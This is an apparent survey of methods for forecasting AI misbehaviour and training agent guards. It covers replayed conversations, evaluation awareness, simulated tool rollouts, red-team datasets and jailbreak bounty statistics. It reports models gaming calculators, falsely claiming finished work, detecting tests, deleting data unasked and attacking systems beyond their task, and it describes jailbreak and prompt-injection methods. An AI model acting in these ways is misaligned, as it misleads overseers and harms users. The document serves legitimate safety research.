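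The evidence on finding new failures is weaker. An audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have revealed calculator hacking before release. This was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI knows of in this period, but it was very common in GPT-5.1 and therefore easy to find. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, as the third hypothesis predicted. A failure at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the researchers assumed that their audit catches anything that appears at least ten times. Detecting one very common failure is weak evidence for that assumption.

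OpenAI has used the method for later releases but has not always been able to check its forecasts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it changed the simulation so much after forecasting GPT-5.5's failure rates that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the actual rates. Removing identifying details from the conversations to protect privacy can also distort the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecasts a rise in fabricated facts but warns that this removal may have caused false alarms in that category.

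OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, by comparing two simulations in which Sol and GPT-5.5 each answered openings from GPT-5.5's conversations. Any mismatch that affected both models equally would therefore cancel out. Sol's simulated rate of disallowed sexual content was 40% higher, at 0.07% of replies compared with 0.05% for GPT-5.5, and its rate of harmful mental health replies was about 40% lower. OpenAI used a lenient significance test and did not correct for the number of categories. With 20 categories, such a test could produce about two false positives, so the smaller differences warrant caution. The simulation environment had improved, with median mismatches of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour.

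### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can distort results in either direction. The model may behave well because it expects to be graded, or carelessly because it believes nothing in the test is real.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they gave whole conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each one was real or an evaluation. This shows whether the text contains recognisable signs of a test, even if the model that wrote the replies never mentioned them. Second, they searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. Third, they searched that reasoning for metagaming, which is any thinking about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model.

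| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy says "evaluation" | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The traditional tests included staged opportunities to scheme, impossible coding tasks, ordinary programming problems and a mathematics exam. Exam-style questions and requests to save an answer in a file called solution.py marked them as tests. The real conversations that the detector mistook for tests came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

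The low rates for replays are unsurprising, because everything before the last reply is a real conversation. They are still useful evidence that the simulation adds no obvious signs of its own. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations here, whereas in a forecast the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might notice that they do not sound like its own.

A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to whether it suspects a test, since it can suspect one without writing that down. References to evaluation and training can also overlap. In its work on metagaming, OpenAI describes a model that mentioned both, so it was unclear which it thought it was in.

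Even an explicit suspicion that its surroundings are simulated may not explain what a model did. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the model often considered that it might be in a simulation and sometimes attacked systems outside its task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the institute's view that these attacks would be weaker evidence of danger if they happened only when Astra had correctly recognised a simulation. But the institute also notes that other companies' models have mistaken parts of a real environment for a simulation just before they exceeded their task.

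### Replaying agents

A chat reply usually depends only on the conversation, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Each result depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the original run, and recreating them exactly is often impossible. Connecting an unreleased agent to the live systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a tool simulator, a language model that imitates the output of real tools. If the agent runs a search, the simulator writes plausible results. They tested it on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI employees. All of these were runs for which OpenAI could recover the full state of the code.

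They gave the simulator four aids:

- The original run. If the new agent makes the same tool call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including any temporary failure. Such failures matter because agents often misbehave when a tool breaks unexpectedly.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can run commands there that need no outside connection and return the actual output.
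- A searchable database of tool calls and results from other conversations, which shows what a particular tool's responses usually look like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that it can look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared opening and two continuations, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid that they tested separately helped, and the benefits were cumulative.

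That result applies to one judge, although the researchers improved its instructions over eight rounds, along with the simulator's. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated runs passed for real 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The drop may reflect a better judge, a worse simulation or both. The first aid also helps least when the new agent acts differently from the old one, which is when the developer most needs a good forecast.

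Comparing failure rates tests a simulation more directly than judging whether it looks real. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the rates in real use. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it deployed the model internally.

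The forecast for GPT-6 Astra was better. Across 54,218 replayed coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for behaviour this serious, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. So the finding that GPT-5.2 almost never suspected a test in chats does not carry over to newer models working as agents.

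OpenAI gives two reasons why this may not undermine the forecast. When it excluded tasks where either model expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI also considers the judge's 42.6% figure more informative about evaluation awareness than the gap between 9.6% and 0.76%, because several models produced the original runs.

Neither reason is conclusive. Excluding those tasks removes only the cases where the models wrote down their suspicion. The 42.6% figure measures whether Sol can identify a replay when shown the original beside it, not whether Astra becomes suspicious while it works. A better test would compare Astra's replays with its own real runs. OpenAI does report almost identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated use, which is somewhat reassuring.

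The problem is worse in staged tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41–51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in those tests was not substantial evidence about its alignment. The problem may be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI evaluations that found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

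### A public version for outsiders

Researchers who can't access an AI company's private logs can instead replay conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. Forecasts of failure rates based on these replies missed the real ChatGPT rates by a mean factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

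Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that replaying WildChat conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations were two or three years old. A 2023 conversation could not have contained that failure, so the openings only have to create a situation where it can occur. An individual forecast can still be far off. Sheahan and Carroll needed a margin of about 11-fold in either direction to cover 95% of their results.

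Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning, which the graders use to detect dishonesty. Without it, the mean error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in Williams and colleagues' analysis, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll, who added GPT-5 and the older o3, found a similar rise, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

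Researchers can also use the openings of WildChat conversations to compare models from different companies, since the companies cannot share their private logs. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 of these openings, and the resulting ranking of the models closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staged audits. The model that judged the answers was from OpenAI and may have favoured other OpenAI models, although replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking.

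Sheahan and Carroll found that the public forecasts' errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most relevant to agents as for the others. These six include lying about tools, calculator hacking and false claims of finished work. The ratio may be so much larger than the mean error of 2.44-fold because they included more models and because a few very large misses can dominate an average of raw ratios. They also found a significant difference between the two groups using a score better suited to rare events.

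This is likely because WildChat lacks agent runs. Its chats are also short. About two-thirds of those sampled have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where long agent tasks are much less common than in Codex, so WildChat would probably predict a coding agent's behavior even less accurately. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to help build public collections of long, tool-using sessions with users' consent, and to check them against private data.

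## Simulated agent rollouts

Recordings of serious agent failures are scarce, so researchers who train guards for agents generate many of the runs themselves. It would be unacceptable to let an untested agent empty someone's bank account to record how it happens, but in a simulation the agent can complete the transfer without moving real money.

Guards need whole trajectories because an action can look harmless until you know what came before it. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up graphics software which depends on a particular driver. In a later task, the agent plans to install a newer driver to train a model. Updating a driver is routine, but this update would break the earlier setup. In other runs, all the harm lies in one step, such as emailing a password to a stranger, and a guard should stop that step but allow the ones before it.

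Guards trained on chats do badly at spotting unsafe agent runs. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 1,000 simulated runs averaging nine turns. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 3.8% of the unsafe runs and Qwen3Guard caught 0.4%. Part of the problem is the unfamiliar format. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 safety cases from chat datasets, used a model to rewrite them as longer conversations and agent runs, and trained a small guard on all the versions. The new guard's F1 on ATBench was about 57 points higher than that of the guard it started from, although the training method had also changed.

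### Step-level and trajectory-level labels

A trajectory-level label applies to a whole run, while a step-level label applies to one action, given everything before it. Suppose an agent reads an email, opens a spreadsheet and then sends the spreadsheet to a stranger. Labeling the whole run unsafe is enough for a guard that audits finished runs, but a guard that has to block the third action before it happens needs step-level labels. If the developer copies the run's label onto every step instead, the guard learns that opening a spreadsheet is unsafe.

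*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDoG, a guard designed to diagnose complete runs, correctly judged 74% of complete runs but only 53% of single actions. Most of its errors were false alarms. In a closer analysis, it recognised 98.8% of unsafe examples but only 26.5% of safe ones.

Even a step-level label can be unclear about what it marks. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) discusses a benchmark run in which a user asks a phone agent to clear the cache. The benchmark labels step 7 "destructive", but at that step the agent only taps "Show all items", and it doesn't confirm the deletion until step 28. A guard trained on that label would learn to block users from viewing their own files.

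Zhang and colleagues use two labels instead. "Unsafe" marks only the action that commits the violation, and "block" covers the steps at which stopping the agent is justified. If the agent selects the wrong recipient for a payment at step 6 and confirms the payment at step 9, the guard may block at any point from step 6 but must block at step 9. At step 9, the training reward for the blocking decision is +2 for blocking and −2 for allowing the action. The reward is 0 for either choice at steps 6 to 8. At any other step, it is +1 for allowing the action and −1 for blocking it.

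### StepGuard's pipeline

Zheng and colleagues generate their training data with GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model that writes the plans, plays the agent, invents most tool results, labels the actions and audits the outcome. The pipeline works as follows:

1. **Plan a scenario.** The program picks a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail, a type of harm and 8 to 15 tools. GLM-5.1 drafts a task that fits them and turns it into a structured plan. The plan records whether each value in a tool call should come from the user, an earlier tool result or the system.
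2. **Place the risk.** The plan marks exactly one action as the first unsafe one. If a plan has none or several, GLM-5.1 tries again, and after three failures the program drops the scenario.
3. **Generate thoughts and actions.** GLM-5.1 writes the agent's thought without access to the details of the risk, then writes the action with the full plan in view.
4. **Simulate the tool results.** Calculators and search tools follow fixed templates. For other tools, GLM-5.1 invents a result from the tool's description and the details of the call. If the risk is an attack hidden in a tool's output, the simulator inserts it at the planned step.
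5. **Write safe versions.** The program keeps the run up to the unsafe action and generates two new endings. In one the agent refuses, and in the other it points out the risk and finishes the task safely. GLM-5.1 also writes a separate harmless run with the same tools, so that the guard cannot treat a tool's name as a sign of danger.
6. **Label and validate.** GLM-5.1 labels each action safe or unsafe and explains why. A set of rules then checks that the tool calls are well formed and that their values come from where the plan says. Finally, GLM-5.1 scores each group of four runs from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including whether the marked action really is the unsafe one. A group needs at least 14 of the 18 points and no zeros.

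The last check, an audit, removes most of the groups. In one batch of 5,250 groups, 5,048 passed the rules and 1,630 (31% of the batch) passed both the rules and the audit. That batch covered indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page.

Across all batches, the pipeline kept 10,815 records, of which 73% were safe. Zheng and colleagues used 7,000 of them, 3,000 for supervised fine-tuning and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. These were split evenly between safe and unsafe records, and between single actions and complete runs. But indirect prompt injection accounts for 63% of the pool, and openly malicious requests for only 2%.

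### What StepGuard gained

The trained guard has 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. On average across benchmarks, it correctly judged 83.0% of complete runs and 84.8% of single actions, compared with 83.0% and 81.3% for GPT-5.4. TS-Guard, an earlier guard for single actions, scored 84.0% on single actions but 71.5% on complete runs.

In several ablations, the researchers removed or changed one ingredient at a time to see which data helped. Adding labels for partial runs raised accuracy on complete runs from 80.4% to 83.8%. Including the harmless runs with the same tools raised F1 from 69.2 to 75.2 on a benchmark of single actions that includes many malicious requests. Adding 1,000 examples of openly harmful intent from another dataset raised F1 on that benchmark by a further 7.8 points, so the shortage of such requests in the pool had lowered the score.

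A guard trained on only two sources of risk correctly classified 74.9% of runs involving six other sources, compared with 76.8% for a guard trained on all eight. This is encouraging, but the test runs came from ATBench, which shares its list of risks and several of its researchers with StepGuard. Runs with new risks may be easier to classify when they come from a pipeline similar to the one that produced the training runs.

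Although its training data was balanced, the guard correctly classified 91.1% of unsafe examples but only 69.3% of safe ones after supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, Zheng and colleagues therefore gave more weight to whichever class the guard was classifying less accurately. The weight is roughly $1 + 2g$, where $g$ is the accuracy gap, so a gap of 10 percentage points gives the weaker class about 20% more weight. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy on safe examples from 75.3% to 78.4% and lowered it on unsafe ones from 88.3% to 86.4%. The change made a larger difference in live use. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in an agent's emails and documents, the guarded agent's score on ordinary tasks rose from 85.3% to 90.7%, while the attack success rate rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%.

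The most independent test used 100 hand-checked agent runs from an Nvidia dataset. StepGuard judged 82 correctly, against 56 for TS-Guard and 57 for AgentDoG. It wrongly flagged 12 of the 50 safe runs. Half of those 50 contained an attack the agent had resisted, so the false-alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary traffic. Across the other benchmarks, 44% of StepGuard's false alarms were for harmless uses of sensitive tools, the mistake the extra harmless runs were supposed to prevent.

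### Three other designs

Xiong and colleagues also use language models to imitate tools, but they select runs by outcome. One model acts as the agent and another as its tools. A reviewer keeps the run only if it is consistent and complete and shows the risk the scenario was meant to produce. Otherwise the pipeline tries again, up to a limit. GPT-5.5 then cuts each run at key decisions, labels the part before each cut as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarises what happens afterwards. This gives 75,180 examples. The guard learns to forecast the rest of the run before judging the part it has read.

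Removing forecasting raised the rate of successful attacks on LPS-Bench, a benchmark of long computer tasks, from 7.5% to 21.1%, and lowered performance on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks from 68.0% to 52.6%. However, selecting runs by outcome can distort the forecasts. Suppose 1,000 agents read the same malicious email and 50 obey it. If the pipeline keeps only those 50, the guard learns that such an email nearly always leads to harm. Adding safe examples reduces this bias but does not restore the real proportions.

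Zhang and colleagues instead set up 32 phone apps, 22 of them imitations and 10 real apps with prepared data. Each app has a backend program that stores its state and records what every action changes. A run counts as unsafe only if a forbidden change occurred, such as a payment to the wrong person. The backend's records show what happened, but a model still has to judge whether the user had authorised it. Each unsafe run has a counterpart in which the same operation is permitted, usually because the user asked for it. The training set contains 21,605 steps from 2,239 runs.

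The guard is small enough to run on a phone. On a new test set with 210 unsafe runs and their permitted counterparts, it stopped 76.2% of violations, compared with 64.5% for the same model before training. It blocked 15.7% of the permitted runs, down from 75.7%. Its results were almost the same on apps missing from the training data (76.0%) as on familiar ones (76.7%), although the same pipeline had produced both.

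Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RePolicy*, start from the fact that an action may be fine in a personal workspace but forbidden on a shared system. A language model writes each run from a chosen set of tools and an environment. The researchers then attach a written policy that covers the operation, along with a label and an explanation based on that policy. The dataset has more than 20,000 runs, and the policy library has 30 entries. During training, the guard model must pick the right policy from a list that includes decoys before it judges the run.

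This guard averaged an F1 of 88.2 over six benchmarks, compared with 84.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 58.5 for the guard's base model. But 74% of the test runs are unsafe, so even a program that calls every run unsafe would average 79.8. On OpenAgentSafety, where the recorded agents used real browsers, shells and messaging tools, the guard scored 62.8, below the 79.1 that program would score.

Jiang and colleagues tested their guard only on recorded runs. The others also tested theirs on live agents:

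| Guard | Test | Successful attacks: no guard → guard | Useful work: no guard → guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | AgentDojo | 25.1% → 1.2% | 89.7% → 90.7% |
| StepGuard | AgentDyn | 21.2% → 9.3% | 73.3% → 66.7% |
| StepGuard | AgentHarm (harm score) | 22.8 → 3.4 | 70.9% → 52.8% |
| JANUS | AgentDojo | 16.6% → 5.4% | 68.0% → 68.0% |
| JANUS | Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3% → 6.8% | not reported |
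| JANUS | AgentLAB | 28.8% → 8.8% | not reported |
| JANUS | LPS-Bench | 84.2% → 7.5% | not reported |
| MobileGrail | GhostEI-Bench | 11.8% → 2.7% | 43.6% → 52.7% |

All three guards prevented most attacks, but they differed in how much they disrupted legitimate work. On AgentHarm, where users ask for harmful things outright, agents completed much less legitimate work with StepGuard. JANUS cut successful attacks most on LPS-Bench, but this result is hard to judge without a figure for useful work, because a guard that blocked everything would have a 0% attack success rate. Xiong and colleagues also cite the LPS-Bench paper as a source for the agent mistakes they simulate, so the training data and the test share some kinds of failure. MobileGrail fully stopped fewer attacks than it appears from the table, because partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18 of the 110 tasks.

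Scores from different papers are hard to compare even on the same benchmark. Zheng and colleagues report an F1 of 69.8 for GPT-5.4 on ATBench, while Li and colleagues report 76.7 and Jiang and colleagues report 96.8. Different instructions to the model may explain much of the variation.

### How simulation biases the data

The researchers mostly did not measure how far their simulated runs differ from real ones, but the pipelines' designs suggest several biases.

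Simulated tools are probably too reliable. A model that generates a result from a tool's description will tend to return a complete, relevant answer, whereas real tools time out, cut off files and return stale data. A simulated tool can also contradict earlier events, for example by listing a file that the agent deleted ten steps earlier. MobileGrail's backends avoid that problem, but only for the apps that someone has built.

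The failures in these rollouts are scripted. In StepGuard's pipeline, the agent takes the unsafe action because it is in the plan. Zhang and colleagues gave their agent a high-level plan, which it could ignore, because most attacks failed without one. This suggests that spontaneous failures were too rare to collect easily. A scripted failure may lack the confusion or gradual drift that leads up to a real one. StepGuard's plans also require a single first unsafe action, which excludes runs where people would disagree about which step that was. None of StepGuard's eight risk sources is a mistake that starts with the agent, such as the overeager deletions in Anthropic's real traffic.

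A guard can learn to judge safety by the habits of the model that generated its training runs. In StepGuard's safe endings, the agent either refuses in one sentence, and the run typically stops, or explains the risk before continuing. Real agents often ignore a malicious instruction without mentioning it. A guard trained on these runs could learn that an agent that doesn't mention a risk has been fooled by it. This may have contributed to StepGuard's false alarms, 26% of which were runs where the agent had safely handled something suspicious.

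One way to check for such shortcuts is to test on runs from other sources. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 runs from ATBench's generator, and its accuracy on R-Judge, a benchmark of real agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. The model therefore learned something that applies beyond the simulation, though it may also have learned some shortcuts. Reinforcement learning on Jiang and colleagues' synthetic runs improved their guard on five benchmarks, including R-Judge, but reduced its F1 on OpenAgentSafety from 72.2 to 62.8. The guard may have adapted too closely to simulated tools, but the benchmark has only 289 runs, too few to prove it.

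Filters remove ambiguous cases along with badly written ones. StepGuard's auditor rejects a group when the marked action is not clearly the unsafe one, which may be because the script is poor or because sensible people would disagree about the situation. Zheng and colleagues also left controversial cases out of one of their tests, so the score does not measure what the guard lost by never training on them. Other designs keep some of the uncertainty. About 30% of JANUS's examples are labeled "potentially unsafe", and MobileGrail accepts either verdict when the screen does not make clear whether a button would act at once or ask for confirmation.

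### Which automatic labels hold up

After automatic filtering, five members of Li's team checked every run in ATBench, with two reviewing each run and a third settling disagreements. They changed only five of the 1,000 safe/unsafe labels, four of them from unsafe to safe.

The finer labels needed far more correction. Each unsafe run has one label for where the risk came from, one for how the agent failed and one for the harm that resulted. The reviewers changed at least one of these labels in 129 of the 497 unsafe runs (26%). They changed 165 labels in total: 64 for the source of risk, 67 for the type of failure and 34 for the harm. A developer could therefore use the automatic safe/unsafe labels with some confidence, but should be wary of using the unchecked finer labels to train a guard to explain its verdicts.

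Even the corrected labels are less certain than the audit suggests, because the reviewers checked existing labels rather than choosing their own. In a separate study, three graduate students independently labelled 50 of the unsafe runs. Their answers matched the corrected labels 85% of the time for the source of risk and for the harm, but only 67% of the time for the type of failure. They therefore disagreed with a third of the failure labels, whereas the audit had changed only 13%.

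Li and colleagues did not report a similar blind test of the safe/unsafe labels. GPT-5.4 disagreed with 26% of them. Most of those disagreements are probably the model's mistakes, but reviewers who already know the official label are less likely to notice when it is wrong. The labels do have an advantage over those for real agent runs, because the plan decides whether a simulated run will be safe before the generator writes it, while a model that labels real runs has no plan to check against. The small number of corrections mainly shows that the generator follows the plan and that the filters catch most of the cases where it does not.

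## Red-team cases

Red-team cases come from searching for a system's real weaknesses, whereas the unsafe actions in simulated rollouts are mostly scripted. Many of the attacks are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Others are prompt injections against agents.

### Who produces the cases

Anthropic released an early public collection of 38,961 red-team attacks, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The attacks came from 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who chatted with Anthropic's models and tried to make them behave badly. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a model that scores how harmless a reply is, and used the scores to train safer assistants.

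Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, so they made more per hour by working quickly. Some reused one template and changed only a word or two. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people. The researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful code, although the models' training data included Python code as well as ordinary text.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used attacks that people had made on chatbots on their own initiative. The researchers searched WildChat and a similar public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, starting with conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They kept about 16,850 prompts that still drew a harmful reply, according to Llama Guard, from a lightly safety-trained model. They read some 200 of these and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through the rest and found 105,438 uses of a tactic, which fell into 5,688 distinct groups.

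The average prompt combined about six tactics, compared with about two in the public safety training data of the time. Part of that gap reflects selection, because the researchers kept only prompts that worked. They also lost any attack that the moderation tool or Llama Guard failed to recognise.

A fixed collection of attacks soon becomes less useful, because a model can learn to resist those attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. Developers now rely more on hired experts, bounties and trained attack models, which keep producing new cases.

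*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services, uses experts. People with experience of breaking into computer systems test the model, and experts judge whether the code it produces is dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues, by contrast, did not know whether their crowdworkers could tell working weapons instructions from nonsense.

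A bounty pays for results and lets participants choose their method. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks, which reliably produce forbidden answers to any question. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company is offering $300,000 in prizes for attacks in a public contest that now focuses on agents.

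*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to attack other models. Training starts from ordinary agent tasks, such as web research or coding. For each task, the training program picks a defending model, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a goal such as leaking simulated private data. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits one. Automatic checks reject attacks that change anything a real outsider could not reach. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves the goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes its original task. Both models learn from the result, so each faces a stronger opponent over time.

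OpenAI used about as much computation for this as for the reinforcement learning of its recent main models. In scenarios from a 2025 public contest, GPT-Red succeeded far more often than the human contestants. But the researchers supplied the scenario and the goal, and they acknowledge that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also trains the attacker and defender together, and lets the attacker adapt to the defender's reply at each turn. The attacker gets a head start in training because otherwise the defender can win so often that the attacker has few successes to learn from.

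### From a successful attack to a training example

The developer first has to confirm that the attack caused harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight common automated evaluators on the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models, and one of the researchers labelled every reply by hand. The evaluators all agreed on 928 replies, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled as successful attacks.

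One evaluator rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3 and another rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable, while the human labels showed little difference between them. The evaluator that rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable had flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals as harmful, mostly refusals to help make bombs or other weapons. A guard trained on those labels could learn to classify such refusals as unsafe.

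Wan and colleagues judge whether the model did what the user asked separately from whether the result could cause harm, two questions that evaluators often mix. For example, an absurd fake news story satisfies the request but is unlikely to fool anyone. Oathout and colleagues score the request before reading the reply, because a dangerous reply makes an innocent question look malicious. They then ask what else the user would need in order to do damage. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target.

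An assistant needs an example of what it should have done as well as the label. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) pairs each harmful answer with a short refusal and trains the defender to prefer the refusal. For harmless questions, it trains the defender to prefer its original answer over a refusal. The right response to a prompt injection is usually to ignore the attacker and finish the user's task, because stopping would let the attacker disrupt the work.

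The next step is to add variants and harmless look-alikes. The WildTeaming researchers had language models rewrite plain harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. They gave each disguised request the refusal already written for its plain version, so that a model would learn to respond to the request under the disguise. They also created harmless requests in both plain and disguised-looking forms. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 examples:

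| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50,050 | 82,728 |
| Harmless look-alike | 50,050 | 78,706 |

The researchers added samples of this data to 300,000 general examples and trained several versions of a small Llama 2 model. The version trained on all four types refused 1.6% of the 250 harmless test requests that resembled disguised attacks, while the version trained only on the harmful types refused 54.4%. Leaving out the harmless examples made the model slightly more secure, reducing the success rate of disguised attacks from 1.7% to 0.2%, but few developers would accept so many needless refusals for that gain.

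Training on plain requests was no substitute for training on disguised ones, since a model trained only on the plain examples still complied with 57.5% of the disguised attacks.

Finally, the developer holds some cases back for testing. A random split puts variants of the same attack in both the training and test sets, which makes the test too easy. Developers can instead split by person, as Anthropic did when it tested its guards on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks it had never used in training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back one dataset from each area and all the coding tasks for agents. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks, depending on the held-back group.

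Safety training can look far more protective than it is when tested only on attacks from the pipeline that produced the training data. Before safety training, 71.0% of WildJailbreak's held-back attacks worked on the Llama model, as did 66.0% of a separate set of human-written jailbreaks. Training on WildJailbreak reduced these figures to 1.7% for its own attacks and 14.0% for the human-written ones.

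### What a campaign measures

In January 2026 Anthropic published results from several large red-team campaigns against guards that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model had written the guards' training data from a set of rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave red-teamers eight forbidden questions and asked for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all of them. An automated grader compared each answer with one from an unguarded model and passed it if it scored at least half as high. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if its answers passed on at least six of the eight questions.

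| Guard | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older: checks prompts and replies separately | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 1.00–3.20 | 0.073% |
| Exchange: reads each reply together with its prompt | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.11–3.20 | 0.038% |
| Cascade: a cheap guard passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.29–2.05 | 0.036% |
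| Final: the first check reads the protected model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.01–2.81 | 0.050% |

The rate is the number of vulnerabilities found per query. The interval contains the true rates that could plausibly have produced the observed number of vulnerabilities, if discoveries are independent rare events (a Poisson model). None of the newer guards got its lower rate by refusing more traffic.

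Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the exchange guard cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half. The observed rates match that claim, but the exchange guard's rate is based on only two discoveries, and a third would have raised it by half.

All four intervals overlap, but that alone does not show that the guards are equally secure. Comparing them in pairs is a more direct check. If the older and exchange guards were equally vulnerable, the probability that a discovery involved the exchange guard would equal its share of the queries, $226/921 \approx 0.25$. The exchange guard would then account for two or fewer of the 15 discoveries about 25% of the time by chance. The same calculation for the cascade gives about 11%.

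Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a split this favourable would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to break, but the data provide almost no evidence about which of the three is best.

Even these calculations understate the uncertainty, because discoveries are not independent. Someone who finds one weakness can often turn it into several successful attacks, and many queries are drafts of the same attack.

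The campaigns also differed in ways that affect the rates. The older guard protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange guard and the cascade protected Claude Opus 4, and the final system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the guard matters much more than the model behind it. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, reduced the payments for attacks that answered fewer questions, and stopped deducting queries from participants' credits. The higher reward may have attracted more skilled attackers, which would raise the rate. Free queries may have encouraged participants to send more careless ones, which would lower the rate even if the guard were no better.

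Red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities at the same rate per query in the exchange guard and the cascade, but by their estimates, finding one took less time in the cascade.

No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions from the model behind the cascade. Experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty's result therefore depended on who took part as well as how strong the guard was.

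### How attackers and targets shape the data

A successful attack can enter a dataset only if somebody tries it and the target fails. If $a(x)$ is the probability that the red team tries input $x$, and $v(x)$ is the probability that it works on the target, the successful cases have the distribution

$$q(x) \propto a(x)\,v(x).$$

A red-team campaign does not measure the probability $p(x)$ of meeting an input $x$ in real use, so even a large number of cases cannot show how common such attacks are.

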